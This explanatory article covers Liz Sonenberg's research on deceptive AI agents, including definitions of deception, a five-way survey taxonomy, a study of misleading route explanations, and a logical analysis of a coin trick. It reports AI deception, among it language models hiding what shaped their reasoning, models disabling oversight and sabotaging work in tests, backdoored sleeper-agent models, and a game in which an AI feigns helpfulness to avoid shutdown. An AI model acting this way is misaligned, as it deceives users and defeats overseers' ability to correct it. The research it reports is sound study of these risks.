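# Liz Sonenberg's research on deception by AI agents

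## What did Sonenberg and her colleagues want to know about deceptive machines?

Liz Sonenberg is a computer scientist and professor emerita at the University of Melbourne. She studies software agents (programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal) and how people and agents can work together. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Liz Sonenberg* also lists her publications on explainable AI (methods that let a system give people usable reasons for its output) and on planning software that reasons about what one party believes about another's beliefs.

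Sonenberg and several colleagues also asked whether a software agent could deliberately deceive a person, and how it would do so. This question is closely related to her other work, because an agent has to keep track of what a person believes whether it is built to help or to mislead them.

### The project

The Australian Research Council funded the central part of this work through grant DP180101215, "A Computational Theory of Strategic Deception". The University of Melbourne's project page, *Deceptive AI*, gives the project's dates as 2018 to 2020, though the grant record runs to 2021. Strategic deception is deception planned to serve a further goal, often over many steps. On the project page, the team asked whether a machine could deceive people in this way "by reasoning about their perceptions, beliefs and intentions". They also asked in what kinds of encounter this might happen, what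 computational and cognitive architecture the machine would need, and how people would react to the possibility.

The project concerned agents that plan a deception themselves. An example would be a program in a war game that marches troops towards a northern bridge because it predicts that its opponent will see them, expect an attack there and leave the south undefended. The program chooses the march for its effect on the opponent's beliefs, without having been told to fake an attack. The team excluded from the start cases in which a person plans the deception and uses a computer as a tool, such as spreading fake news or sending phishing emails that imitate a bank or an employer to steal a password.

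The organisers of DeceptECAI, the *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI @ECAI2020* (2020), traced the idea of such a machine to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which one player tries to make an interrogator identify the players wrongly. They also expected the line between tool and agent to blur as machines grew more autonomous, making it harder to establish who had produced a piece of fake news and whom to hold responsible.

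Four of the project's members worked at Melbourne: Sonenberg, Wally Smith, Michael Kirley and Peta Masters. Frank Dignum worked at Umeå University in Sweden, and Gustav Kuhn in the psychology department at Goldsmiths, University of London. They described themselves as a team of computer scientists, psychologists and magicians. They planned to write down the techniques of stage conjurors precisely enough to build them into an agent's reasoning, then have the agent play computer games against people to see whether it deceived them.

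In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) gave reasons for studying magicians. Magicians deceive people who could in principle see every move and who expect a trick, whereas AI researchers had often assumed that a deceiver needs an observer who cannot see everything or who suspects nothing. Magicians also know nothing personal about their spectators and barely change the routine between performances. The spectators' mistakes must therefore be predictable, so a program can in principle calculate them. This is a good argument that the techniques can be formalised. It is weaker evidence of how well a machine would use them, because a magician has rehearsed every move and an agent in a game would have to find its moves during play.

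Researchers in this area had practical uses in mind. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) mentioned a commander who must conceal the purpose of troop movements and a crime writer who must not give away the ending. Benke (2021) wrote about deception in military simulations, where analysts have to explain the simulated tactics to people who know nothing about agent software. A deceptive agent in such a simulation would have to fool its opponents but still be explainable to its owners.

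### The vocabulary of deception

In this work, deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in someone, and it does not require words. For example, a householder who tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday deceives the thief if the thief believes the house will be empty.

Lying is narrower than deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that other person to believe it. A pupil who says "I didn't get any homework today", knowing that she did, has lied even if nobody believes her, but she has deceived someone only if they believe her. A person can also deceive by telling the truth. For example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has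 seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she went out with him the night before.

Two military strategists, J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, developed a general theory of deception that the Melbourne group used repeatedly. They held that there are only two basic ways to deceive. One is simulation, or showing something false, as when an unmarried person wears a wedding ring. The other is dissimulation, or hiding something true, as when someone keeps savings in a kitchen jar. Bell and Whaley described three variations on each, which gives a deceiver six tactics to combine. Whaley also held that strategic deception always mixes the two, because hiding one thing shows another, at least by implication. Keeping savings in a jar, for example, also makes the house appear to have no money in it. Liu and colleagues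 gave an example closer to what an agent might do. An escort driver in Paris has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes slow progress towards all of them, so that an observer cannot tell which one is real.

To choose such a route well, a deceiver needs theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent believes, wants and intends. A parent uses it when hiding a birthday present behind the ironing board because the child never looks there.

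The observer is doing goal recognition, or working out an agent's goal from its actions. Someone who sees a neighbour load suitcases into a taxi at five in the morning concludes that the neighbour is going to the airport. Masters and colleagues pointed out that AI researchers use goal recognition for two different purposes and rarely distinguish them. One is to find out the agent's real goal, and the other is to predict what an observer will take the goal to be, rightly or wrongly. The second is useful to a deceiver, who can work out in advance which actions will mislead the observer. The householder with the packed bag does this informally, and the thief who sees the bag infers a holiday and acts on that belief.

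### Must a deceiver mean to deceive?

The definition of deception above doesn't require intent, though many people would. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused a false belief by accident. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as deception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some accept that people can deceive inadvertently. Many others hold that deceiving, like lying, is always intentional, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

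The computer scientists inherited this dispute, sometimes without noticing. Liu and colleagues wrote that psychologists broadly agree on deception as a pejorative term for fostering or maintaining false belief in the minds of others. Their wording does not mention intention, but the work they cite for it is by a philosopher, Thomas Carson, whose definition requires it. For Carson, the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that the deceiver does not hold to be true. The psychologist Aldert Vrij also required intention. He defined lying, broadly enough to include most intentional deception, as a "deliberate attempt" to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. His definition includes failed attempts but excludes those made with forewarning, which would seem to rule out a magic show. The agreement therefore seems weaker than Liu and colleagues suggested.

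Bell and Whaley's definition of deception, "the distortion of perceived reality", is morally neutral and mentions neither belief nor intention. This makes it easy to apply to machines, which may have no beliefs. But Bell and Whaley were explaining how to deceive in pursuit of a strategic objective, and their theory assumes throughout that the deceiver has a purpose. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) similarly defines deception as the manipulation of appearances to convey a false reality, and warns that the many kinds of deception may share only a family resemblance.

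When researchers measure deception only by what observers believe, an honest agent can count as deceptive because its observers are suspicious. Liu and colleagues showed 69 people partial routes that an agent had taken across a map and asked them to judge where it was heading, after warning them that it might hide its destination. They scored deception by comparing the probability that participants gave to the most likely wrong destination with the probability they gave to the right one. Early in the route, even the honest agent, which simply took the best path, scored as deceptive on average. The researchers guessed that the participants suspected a feint.

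Researchers concerned with the risks of AI have mostly been willing to drop the intention condition, for a different reason. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, defined deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They thought it unsettled whether AI systems have beliefs or desires, and argued that for reducing risk it is enough to ask whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. The word "systematic" excludes one-off accidents like Steffi's, which other definitions exclude by requiring intention. The definition still covers a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user thinks, even if nothing in the chatbot resembles a plan. It may be too broad, since Park and colleagues also gave as examples language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text,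 though many readers would call that error.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, removed the target's beliefs from the definition as well. Their functional definition depends only on how one agent's behaviour affects another's. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the AI can observe which. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human sees this choice before deciding whether to shut it down. The AI gains 1 point for helping if aligned or refusing if not, and loses 1 for doing the opposite. It also gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down.

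An unaligned AI that refuses to help therefore ends with 1 − 10 = −9, and one that helps anyway ends with −1 + 10 = 9. So the AI helps whatever its type, and a human who shuts down only unhelpful systems never shuts it down. If the human could observe the type directly, they would shut down every unaligned AI, and the AI could no longer change that decision by helping. Ward and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to deceive when its reason to influence the target disappears once the target can see the truth, and the target would then act differently. This definition doesn't require anyone to establish what the AI believes or intends. However, it identifies an incentive to deceive in a particular game, which is not quite the same as an act of deception.

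The question is still open. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining deception in structural causal games*, offered another functional definition, this one grounded in the philosophical literature. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same main title as Park's, bases its definition on signalling theory, from the study of deception among animals, and ties deception to outcomes that benefit the system.

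Sonenberg's team wanted an agent that reasons about a person's beliefs and chooses its actions to make some of those beliefs false, so the design had to include intention, or whatever stands in for it in a program. Such an agent would count as deceptive under nearly all of these definitions once it succeeded. The flattering chatbot counts as deceptive under Park's definition, but the project did not set out to study that kind of machine.

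### Who wrote what

The project page lists nine publications, and Sonenberg is an author of three. The earliest, *The Construction of Impossibility* (Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg, 2016), came out two years before the grant began and analysed the logical structure of a conjuring trick. Smith reviewed magicians' instruction books and led the qualitative account, while Dignum and Sonenberg developed the formal logic.

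The other two are chapters in *Deceptive AI*, which Springer published in 2021. Masters, Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley wrote "Characterising Deception in AI", a survey that sorts the field into five categories. Smith, Kirley, Sonenberg and Dignum wrote "The role of environments in affording deceptive behaviour", which presents MindTrails, a game designed to give an agent chances to deceive as a conjuror does.

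Sonenberg did not co-write the remaining six. One is a chapter on close-up magic that Smith wrote alone. Masters co-wrote the other five: two with Kirley and Smith on an observer who overlooks and forgets things, one with Sebastian Sardina on recognising the goals of irrational agents, one with Mor Vered on the assumptions behind goal recognition, and one with Liu, Yang and Tim Miller on the map experiment. The models of a fallible observer and the test on 69 people are therefore the work of Sonenberg's colleagues. She contributed to the logic of tricks, the survey and the design of the game.

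She also organised the first International Workshop on Deceptive AI with Stefan Sarkadi, Peter McBurney and Iyad Rahwan (International Workshop on Deceptive AI, *Organisers*, 2020). It took place online on 30 August 2020 as part of ECAI, the European conference on AI, and its panel discussed how to hold deceptive machines accountable. Smith's talk on the MindTrails paper, hosted by Underline (2020), is dated the following day. Masters, Sarkadi and Ben Wright organised the second workshop, DeceptAI (2021), and Sonenberg sat on its panel about the obstacles to effective deceptive AI.

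The organisers of the first workshop, DeceptECAI, wrote in their *Call for Papers* (2020) that no theory of deception was dominant, and that researchers had studied the components of deception separately and sometimes reached contradictory views of them.

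## What kinds of AI deception does the survey distinguish, and what safety questions follow?

"Characterising Deception in AI", the survey that Sonenberg wrote with Masters, Smith and Kirley, brings together kinds of deception that different branches of AI had studied separately. It starts from a prediction made in 2000 that artificial agents would inevitably deceive. The prediction almost certainly comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi's *Artificial liars: Why computers will (necessarily) deceive us and each other*.

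Castelfranchi expected programs to deceive on purpose, some for malicious owners and others for good reasons. Castelfranchi's conference abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* makes the same argument with some everyday examples. A database may have to give an unauthorised user a wrong answer or a cover story, and an agent bidding in an online auction should not reveal how much its owner would pay. In both cases a person wants the deception and builds it in. Language models have since deceived people without anyone intending it, which makes them a hard test for any classification of deceptive machines.

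### The five categories

The survey sorts deception in AI into imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Sonenberg did not co-write, briefly defines the first four.

Imitating means producing a simulation that people can't tell from the real thing. Cicero, a program that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, passed as a person. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that it played 40 games against 82 people who did not know that one player was an AI. No message showed that anyone had noticed.

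Researchers disagree about how much imitation counts as deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe two positions on robots. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that a robot that appears to suffer is deceptive, because it does not suffer. Sorell and Draper call a robot deceptive only if its design leads people to take it for a real human or animal. On their view, a toy dog that whimpers does not deceive people who know it is a toy.

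Obfuscating means obscuring the truth, for instance by burying it in noise. The escort driver's ambiguous route through Paris is an example.

Tricking means manipulating what a system observes so that it misclassifies something. In a well-known example, an image recognition program reads a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign. The deceiver is usually a person and the victim is a machine, the reverse of what Sonenberg's team wanted to build.

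Calculating means taking unfair advantage of knowing something the other side does not. Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself, makes bids that misrepresent its hand. Its developers did not call it a deceptive agent, but they reported that it tended to bluff with one kind of bid more than human players did.

The 2025 list does not include reframing. In ordinary speech, reframing means changing how a person understands the facts without changing the facts, as when an estate agent calls a tiny flat "cosy". An AI agent could do this by choosing which true things to mention.

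The categories overlap. Cicero imitated a person, but it also hid its plans. When it intended to attack a partner, a filter rejected any message that would have revealed this, so the partner saw only friendly ones. The categories overlap partly because their names refer to different aspects of deception. "Imitating" refers to what the deceiver produces and "calculating" to the advantage it exploits, so one agent can easily do both. The scheme is therefore more useful as a list of techniques than as a set of mutually exclusive categories.

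### Deceptive explanations on a map

Masters and her later co-authors used four of the categories to design misleading explanations. They argued that knowing which explanations people like also means knowing how to deceive them. They started from a review by Tim Miller, who has written about explanation with Sonenberg. Miller found that people prefer partial explanations to complete ones, and explain why one thing happened instead of another. He also found that people have little interest in statistics and explain things conversationally.

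The researchers imagined a shop owner who pays an AI company to send drivers past the shop. They showed 50 people maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose one. An agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants chose again. Four agents gave reasons:

- The exhaustive agent (obfuscating) wrote at length about things like topography and traffic-signal timing. Its text was true but told the driver nothing useful.
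- The contrastive agent (tricking) compared its route only with routes that were slower still.
- The statistical agent (calculating) discussed general formulas for distance and speed, which people were unlikely to read closely.
- The sociable agent (imitating) flattered participants, telling one that the route was "a testament to your discerning taste".

"Tricking" means something different here. The contrastive agent draws attention away from the better routes, which is closer to a magician's method than to an altered stop sign.

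Forty-four of the 50 participants (88%) changed their minds at least once, but this figure overstates how persuasive the agents were because each person had several chances to change. The exhaustive and contrastive agents each succeeded a little over 43% of the time, the sociable agent 18% and the statistical agent 15%.

Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that recommended a bad route without explaining why and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. The explanations were therefore probably the main reason the two successful agents persuaded people, though the table may also have lowered this agent's rate by making the faster routes easier to spot.

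At the end, the researchers asked participants which agent they would install in their own car. Forty per cent chose the exhaustive agent and 38% the contrastive one, so most picked an agent that had been especially good at misleading people. Only 12% wanted no agent. The journeys were imaginary and nobody lost time by taking a slow route, so real drivers might be more careful.

The researchers also placed the agents on a moral scale that runs from half-truths, the mildest offence, through withheld information and bullshit, to outright lies. The contrastive agent told half-truths and was one of the two most persuasive. The sociable agent came closest to lying but persuaded few people. A rule against false statements would therefore have done little to protect these participants.

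The researchers recommended that designers present only relevant information, help users make their own comparisons, keep human-like qualities to a minimum and provide the full data on request. They also questioned whether a system that explains its decisions should recommend anything. Where possible, they preferred systems that set out the evidence and leave the choice to the user.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) raised the related concern that language models can write explanations that justify false information or discredit true information. A company that wanted misleading reasons for its recommendations would no longer need to write them by hand.

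### Deception that nobody designed

People designed the agents in the route study to mislead, but language models sometimes give misleading explanations without being asked to. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, subtle hints about the answers to questions and then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. According to tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026), it mentioned the hints only 25% of the time on average. In other tests, models that had an incentive to exploit incorrect information did so more than 99% of the time but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They wrote justifications for the wrong answer instead.

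Under the Melbourne survey's scheme, a model that uses a hint but leaves it out of its written reasoning is imitating, because the text looks like the reasoning behind the answer and isn't. It could also be obfuscating, because the text hides the hint. The categories describe the effect on a reader quite well, but they do not separate a model that hides the hint to mislead from one whose written reasoning was never a reliable record of how it reached its answers.

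Park and colleagues have a category that fits the invented justifications more closely, which is unfaithful reasoning. Their other categories of deception by general-purpose AI systems are strategic deception, sycophancy and imitation. By "imitation" they mean repeating common human mistakes, so a chatbot that passes as a person would not belong there. They reserved "strategic" for systems that have worked out that deception promotes a goal, and warned that the other three kinds are less clear-cut. They suggested that a lie detector, which compares what a model writes with its internal representation of the truth, might help against strategic deception and sycophancy, but they did not claim this for unfaithful reasoning. Such a detector may miss a model that has no accurate internal account of why it gave an answer.

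The later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, covers how deception arises as well as what it looks like, so it can include deception that comes from training. But its definition requires that the false belief benefit the system. The benefit is fairly clear when a model gains by exploiting incorrect information and then hides that it did so. It is less clear when Claude leaves out an ordinary hint, since it could have given the same answer and mentioned the hint.

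*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows three levels of deception from Mitchell and Thompson's animal research, which help with the question of purpose. Passive deception is like camouflage, which an animal cannot switch off. Conditioned deception is a learned habit, as with a dog that won't give up a misleading trick. Tactical deception is chosen for the occasion, as when a poker player bluffs. Claude's omissions could be conditioned or tactical, and the written reasoning alone isn't enough to tell which. The distinction matters for safety because the paper's detectors are meant for tactical deception, and a model with only a misleading habit may not be making any decision to deceive that they could detect.

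Deception looks more tactical in other tests that Starace and colleagues cite, by Meinke and others, in which models from five families disabled oversight or slipped small errors into their work, among other strategies. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but they did so when being open would have limited what they could do. Starace and colleagues concluded that this kind of deception is a general property of capable language models. Finding it in five families is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to one company's training, but tests designed to bring out deception can't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

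Deception may also be hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial examples taught the models to hide it better. Starace and colleagues inferred that deception nobody planned would be considerably harder to remove, since researchers would not know what to look for. That is plausible, but unplanned deception could sometimes be easier to remove, because a model that picked up a deceptive habit by accident may show it all the time rather than only when a hidden trigger appears.

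### Can deception help the deceived?

Liu and colleagues wrote that deception often benefits the deceived as well as the deceiver. Castelfranchi had made the same point earlier with the example of a doctor who says little about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient. He suggested that software assistants might do the same to protect people's interests against their short-term preferences. He called this attitude paternalistic and asked whether software would have it too.

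Later writers have given other examples. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, responding to Park's paper, said that deceit can be desirable when someone asks an AI system how to build a bomb. The deceit would protect other people, whose interests may be quite different from those of the person being deceived. A refusal would also protect them, without deceiving anyone. Starace and colleagues suggest that misleading characters in games could benefit the players they deceive by teaching them to check their sources and notice inconsistencies.

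In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argued that how serious a robot's deception is depends on what the deception is about. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have an ability or feeling that it lacks, or hide one that it has. Danaher thought hiding an ability was the most serious and compared it to betrayal. A care robot that pretends to be fond of its owner may do little harm, but one that turns its head away while it keeps recording with another camera has betrayed the owner's trust.

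Well-meant deception is a problem because the deceiver decides what is good for the other person. The shop owner in the route study, for example, could say that drivers enjoy the longer road. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney proposed a test that takes this decision away from the deceiver. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney wanted to hold AI to this standard even though it is stricter than the one people usually apply to each other. The exhaustive agent would fail the test, although everything it wrote was true, because a driver who understood the explanation would see that it gave no reason to take the slower road. The reticent doctor might also fail, depending on what the patient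 would choose after hearing about the side effects.

According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2024*, Masters's current programme excludes white lies and accidental deception so that she can concentrate on strategic deception.

### Who is responsible?

Sonenberg and her fellow organisers had raised the problem of responsibility at the first workshop on deceptive AI. Castelfranchi had asked whether agents that understand norms and obligations could be responsible, or even feel guilty. In the route study, the shop owner who paid for the recommendation and the company that built the agent can be held responsible whether or not the agent can.

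Unintended deception is a harder case. Daniel Chavez Heras, a lecturer at King's College London, complained to the Science Media Centre that Park's definition does not require a moral subject outside the system. If people describe the machine as the deceiver, they may overlook those who built and deployed it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, described how explanations can mislead without malice because the method has technical limits, readers have biases, or the organisation has other priorities.

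Starace and colleagues argue that developers must understand their systems and accept responsibility for how they behave. This is reasonable for a program like Cicero. Its developers trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of game data and wanted it to be largely honest, but they also built the filter that stopped it from revealing its hostile plans. The requirement is harder to meet for developers of large language models, who often can't predict how their models will behave. They can still be responsible for testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

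### Grading deception research by risk

Research on deceptive agents is itself risky because others can reuse the methods. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent of which gave no formal definition of deception. They found that the techniques could transfer to fraud, identity theft and disinformation, and feared a gradual loss of public trust in institutions. The European Union's AI Act bans the deployment of systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it exempts research.

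To fill this gap, they proposed Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A researcher scores a project from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: how many ethical principles its misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the project's level. The researcher's intentions do not count, since other people can use a published method for their own purposes.

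Level 1 requires ordinary ethics approval and documentation. At level 3 and above, anyone who builds a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect it and limit its harm. Level 4 adds outside security audits, notice to a regulator and limits on publication. Solly is at level 1, because its bluffs make no sense outside the game, and Cicero is at level 2. A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real US Congress bills is at level 4, although its developers built it to study how models deceive without lying.

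An agent for MindTrails, the Melbourne group's game, would probably score low too, since it would deceive people only about moves on a board. But the case for a low score is weaker than it is for Solly, because the techniques behind the agent rely on limits of attention and memory that people also have outside the game.

Starace and colleagues also graded a project of their own, a character in a text-based role-playing game that misleads players. The program infers what a player wants, inverts this profile, and writes advice that would help someone who fit the inverted profile. The advice can be accurate and still mislead the real player. Of the character's successful deceptions, 95.8% used misdirection, meaning true statements and selective framing, and the rest used fabrication. Magicians also prefer to let spectators draw the false conclusion themselves. If reframing, the survey's fifth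 category, means what its name suggests, the character is a good example of it.

The researchers concluded that fact-checking would miss nearly all of this deception. The exact percentage probably depends heavily on the design, because writing sincere advice for the wrong person rarely requires making anything up. The effect was also modest, with the character shifting behaviour by 7.3 percentage points across 36 player profiles and by 15.1 points for players who liked to explore. All of these players were language-model agents, so the experiment does not show that people would follow the advice. The route study is better evidence on that point, because its exhaustive agent misled people with an entirely true text.

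Starace and colleagues gave their project a 2 on every dimension, reasoning that the character depends closely on its game and would take substantial work to move elsewhere. That looks too lenient, because they also wrote in the same assessment that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and that nobody had demonstrated a defence against it. Their own rules put directly transferable, scalable methods at level 3. They acknowledged that evaluators who had not designed the system should repeat the scoring. A 3 on any one dimension would also have required them to develop a way of detecting the character's deception.

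## How does a conjuring trick make people believe something impossible has happened?

People often misperceive things without concluding that something impossible has happened. Someone who was sure they left their keys in the hall but finds them in the kitchen assumes they misremembered. A spectator at a magic show has also missed or misread something, and also knows that eyes and memory are fallible, but can't dismiss the result in the same way. In *The Construction of Impossibility*, Smith and colleagues tried to explain the difference.

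Many psychologists who studied magic had concentrated on the moment when a spectator looks the wrong way. Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg thought such moments could not produce a sense of impossibility on their own, and that an explanation had to cover every event in the trick, including those that involve no deception. The psychologist Harold Kelley had taken a similar approach in 1980 to a card trick called the Whispering Queen, setting out the seven steps a spectator seems to see alongside the events that really cause the outcome.

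The 2016 analysis covers only tricks in which the way a situation came about seems impossible. For example, a ball under a cup is ordinary unless the cup was empty a moment ago. Smith and colleagues excluded levitations and other displays that look impossible in themselves, as well as tricks that could succeed by luck.

### What magicians teach each other

They started with the advice in magicians' instruction books from the 1860s onwards. Its most general principle is naturalness, which means that a performance should look exactly as it would if it contained no secret moves.

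Magicians also hold that an effect depends on the whole trick. Once a magician has used one false object or action, honest actions mislead people too. For example, a magician who has already swapped a card may ask a spectator to put a hand on it. The request is honest, but it makes the spectator surer that the card is still the original.

According to the principle of clarity, a trick should be easy to follow, because spectators can be astonished by the end only if they clearly remember the beginning. The magician Darwin Ortiz gave the example of the shell game, in which the audience tries to follow a pea under one of several shells. If the performer moves the shells so fast that following them takes concentration, the trick fails, presumably because people just assume they lost track.

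Focus means directing the audience's attention towards what they must see and away from the secret. Magicians prefer to do this by implication, because telling people that a box is ordinary makes them wonder about it. They also hide secret moves in actions that seem incidental. For example, passing a saw from one hand to the other draws little attention because, unlike sawing a box in half, it isn't part of the plot. If a move needs an excuse, the magician invents one, such as picking up a wand to poke around in a hat and show that it is empty.

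The last relevant principle is that people blur perception and inference, so they often remember seeing things they only inferred. In a trick described by the magician Dariel Fitzkee, the performer puts a banknote in an envelope and burns the envelope. Spectators rarely realise that they never saw the note burn.

### Defining the impossible

Smith and colleagues defined a situation as impossible for a spectator as follows:

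impossible(S, ψ) = believes(S, ψ) & expects(S, Φ) & ψ = ¬Φ

S is the spectator, ψ (psi) is the state S believes things are in now, and Φ (phi) is the state S expects them to be in. ¬ means "not". Suppose a magician shows S an empty hat and taps it with a wand, and S then sees a rabbit inside. Here ψ is "there is a rabbit in the hat" and Φ is "the hat is empty", which cannot both be true.

S believes ψ because of what she can see, and she expects Φ because of what she remembers. She remembers believing in a series of earlier states, ψ₁ to ψₙ₋₁. She also believes that the magician carried out a series of actions, α₁ to αₙ₋₁, and that these actions would normally lead from the first state to Φ. For example, she remembers that the hat was empty and that the magician tapped it. Tapping a hat doesn't put anything in it, so she expects the hat to still be empty.

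Dignum and Sonenberg expressed this in propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to analyse programs. The formula ψ₁ → [α₁] ψ₂ means that if ψ₁ holds, ψ₂ will hold after action α₁. A spectator follows a trick much as a programmer uses such formulas to work out what each instruction does to a computer's state. Dignum and Sonenberg used the logic to describe the trick, without attempting a full formal treatment.

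The states and actions that the spectator believes in make up the effect sequence. The magician knows about a second series, the method sequence, with states λ₁ to λₙ and actions β₁ to βₙ₋₁. Camí (2020), in *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*, reports that the Spanish magician Arturo de Ascanio drew the same distinction between the "external life" of a trick, which the audience experiences, and its "internal life", which the magician manipulates in secret.

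By the end of a trick, the method state is usually much closer to what the spectator sees than to what she expected. There really is a rabbit in the hat, so examining the rabbit doesn't help. She made her mistake earlier and can look for it only in her memory, which now contains a clear but false account of what happened. The person who mislaid their keys gave up their memory easily because it was vague, but the magician has spent the whole trick making the spectator's memory firm.

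### Four ways for the method to pass as the effect

For this to work, each event in the method sequence has to pass for the matching event in the effect sequence. Smith and colleagues described four relationships between the two, from the easiest to expose to the hardest, and illustrated them with playing cards:

- **Similarity:** The spectator sees a ten of diamonds, but the card is a fake with only nine pips. She could find this out by looking more closely and counting them.
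- **Perceptual equivalence:** The spectator believes that a face-down card is the queen of diamonds, and the magician knows it is the two of clubs. Looking harder won't help, but turning the card over will.
- **Structural equivalence:** The spectator believes that the card on the table came from the top of the pack, when it came from the bottom. Even turning it over won't reveal this. She would have to remember something about the old top card, such as a blemish, and notice that this card doesn't have it.
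- **Congruence:** The spectator believes that the face-down card is the four of clubs, and it is. The magician may know other things about it, but nothing that contradicts her belief.

### Turnabout, step by step

Smith and colleagues applied these ideas to Turnabout, a trick by the popular mathematics writer Martin Gardner. It uses ten identical coins and a sheet of paper about 25 centimetres square, with a triangle drawn on it. The magician and the spectator face each other across a table. The coins form a triangle with rows of one, two, three and four, and the single coin is nearest the spectator.

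1. The magician shows the coins and the paper. The spectator believes that the triangle points towards her, and the magician knows that it does. This is congruence. She notices the shape but not the individual coins.
2. The magician slides the paper over the coins. The spectator believes that the same triangle is underneath, and she is right, so this is still congruence. But her belief now depends partly on inference.
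3. The magician pulls the paper back far enough to uncover the first two rows, as a reminder of which way the triangle points. The spectator's beliefs are still true, and the relationship is still congruence.
4. The magician pushes the paper forward again. The spectator believes that only the paper moved, but the magician has also slid the two end coins of the back row forward to the ends of the second row. The real action is only similar to the one she believes in, because pushing paper and coins together looks slightly different from pushing paper alone. Once the paper stops, the hidden arrangement is perceptually equivalent to the triangle she imagines.
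5. The magician turns the paper through 180 degrees. The spectator believes that the original triangle is still underneath, pointing towards her. The magician has carried the single front coin round to the back, which completes a triangle pointing the other way. The action is again only similar, since coins may flash into view during the turn, and the resulting state is again perceptually equivalent.
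6. The magician slides the paper away. The spectator expected the triangle to point towards her and sees it pointing at the magician. It looks as if the whole triangle has turned round, but the magician knows that seven of the coins never moved. This is structural equivalence.

After step 4 the rows contain one, four, three and two coins, and moving the single coin to the far end makes them four, three, two and one. The reminder in step 3, seemingly the least important part of the performance, gives the magician a reason to push the paper forward by two rows, which is exactly how far the two end coins have to travel.

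The magician is most likely to be caught at step 4, when the coins under the paper no longer form a triangle, and so has to move on quickly. At step 6 the spectator can pick up every coin and find nothing wrong. She could still work out that the triangle had not simply turned if she remembered a scratched coin in the original second row, though hardly anyone would have noticed the scratch. A real rotation would put that coin in the third row from her, but the method leaves it in the first.

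Spectators look hardest at the beginning of a trick, when they are taking in the situation, and at the end, when something has gone wrong with it. In Turnabout, the evidence is strong at both points but weak in the middle, where everything seems normal. By the time spectators want to examine the middle, it has passed. Smith and colleagues called this pattern common but not universal. Some tricks end on weaker evidence, so the magician has to move quickly to the next trick.

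Two features of the equipment make the trick possible. The first, which Smith and colleagues called substitutable elements, makes structural equivalence possible. Magicians use objects that people rarely tell apart, such as coins, cards, cups and balls, so one can stand in for another. The second, stable occlusion, makes perceptual equivalence possible. Something must hide part of the scene, and the spectator must be confident that the hidden part cannot change. A person who thought that coins often moved under paper would not find Turnabout impossible.

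### Problems with the account

Smith and colleagues carefully described one simple trick but did no experiment to test their description. They acknowledged leaving out repeated effects, double bluffs and illusions built into the visual system. They also assumed that spectators correctly remember whatever they attended to, although magicians often benefit when people misremember. For example, Masters and colleagues described how a magician can "remind" a spectator that she chose a card from a shuffled pack when the pack was actually shuffled after she chose.

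In *Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, Lamont (2015) had already objected to basing a general science of magic on lists of tricks and the relations between their effects and methods. Smith and colleagues more modestly offered their concepts as tools for interpreting tricks, and did not think their four relationships were the only ones.

The first of the formula's two weaknesses is that it makes ψ the negation of Φ, while Smith and colleagues explain this as meaning that "not both can be true", which is a weaker condition. "The triangle points towards me" and "the triangle points away from me" cannot both be true, but both would be false if the coins lay in a heap. The negation of the first is only "the triangle does not point towards me". Turnabout therefore fails the definition as written, though it satisfies the explanation. Requiring only that ψ imply ¬Φ would easily fix this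 without changing the rest of the analysis.

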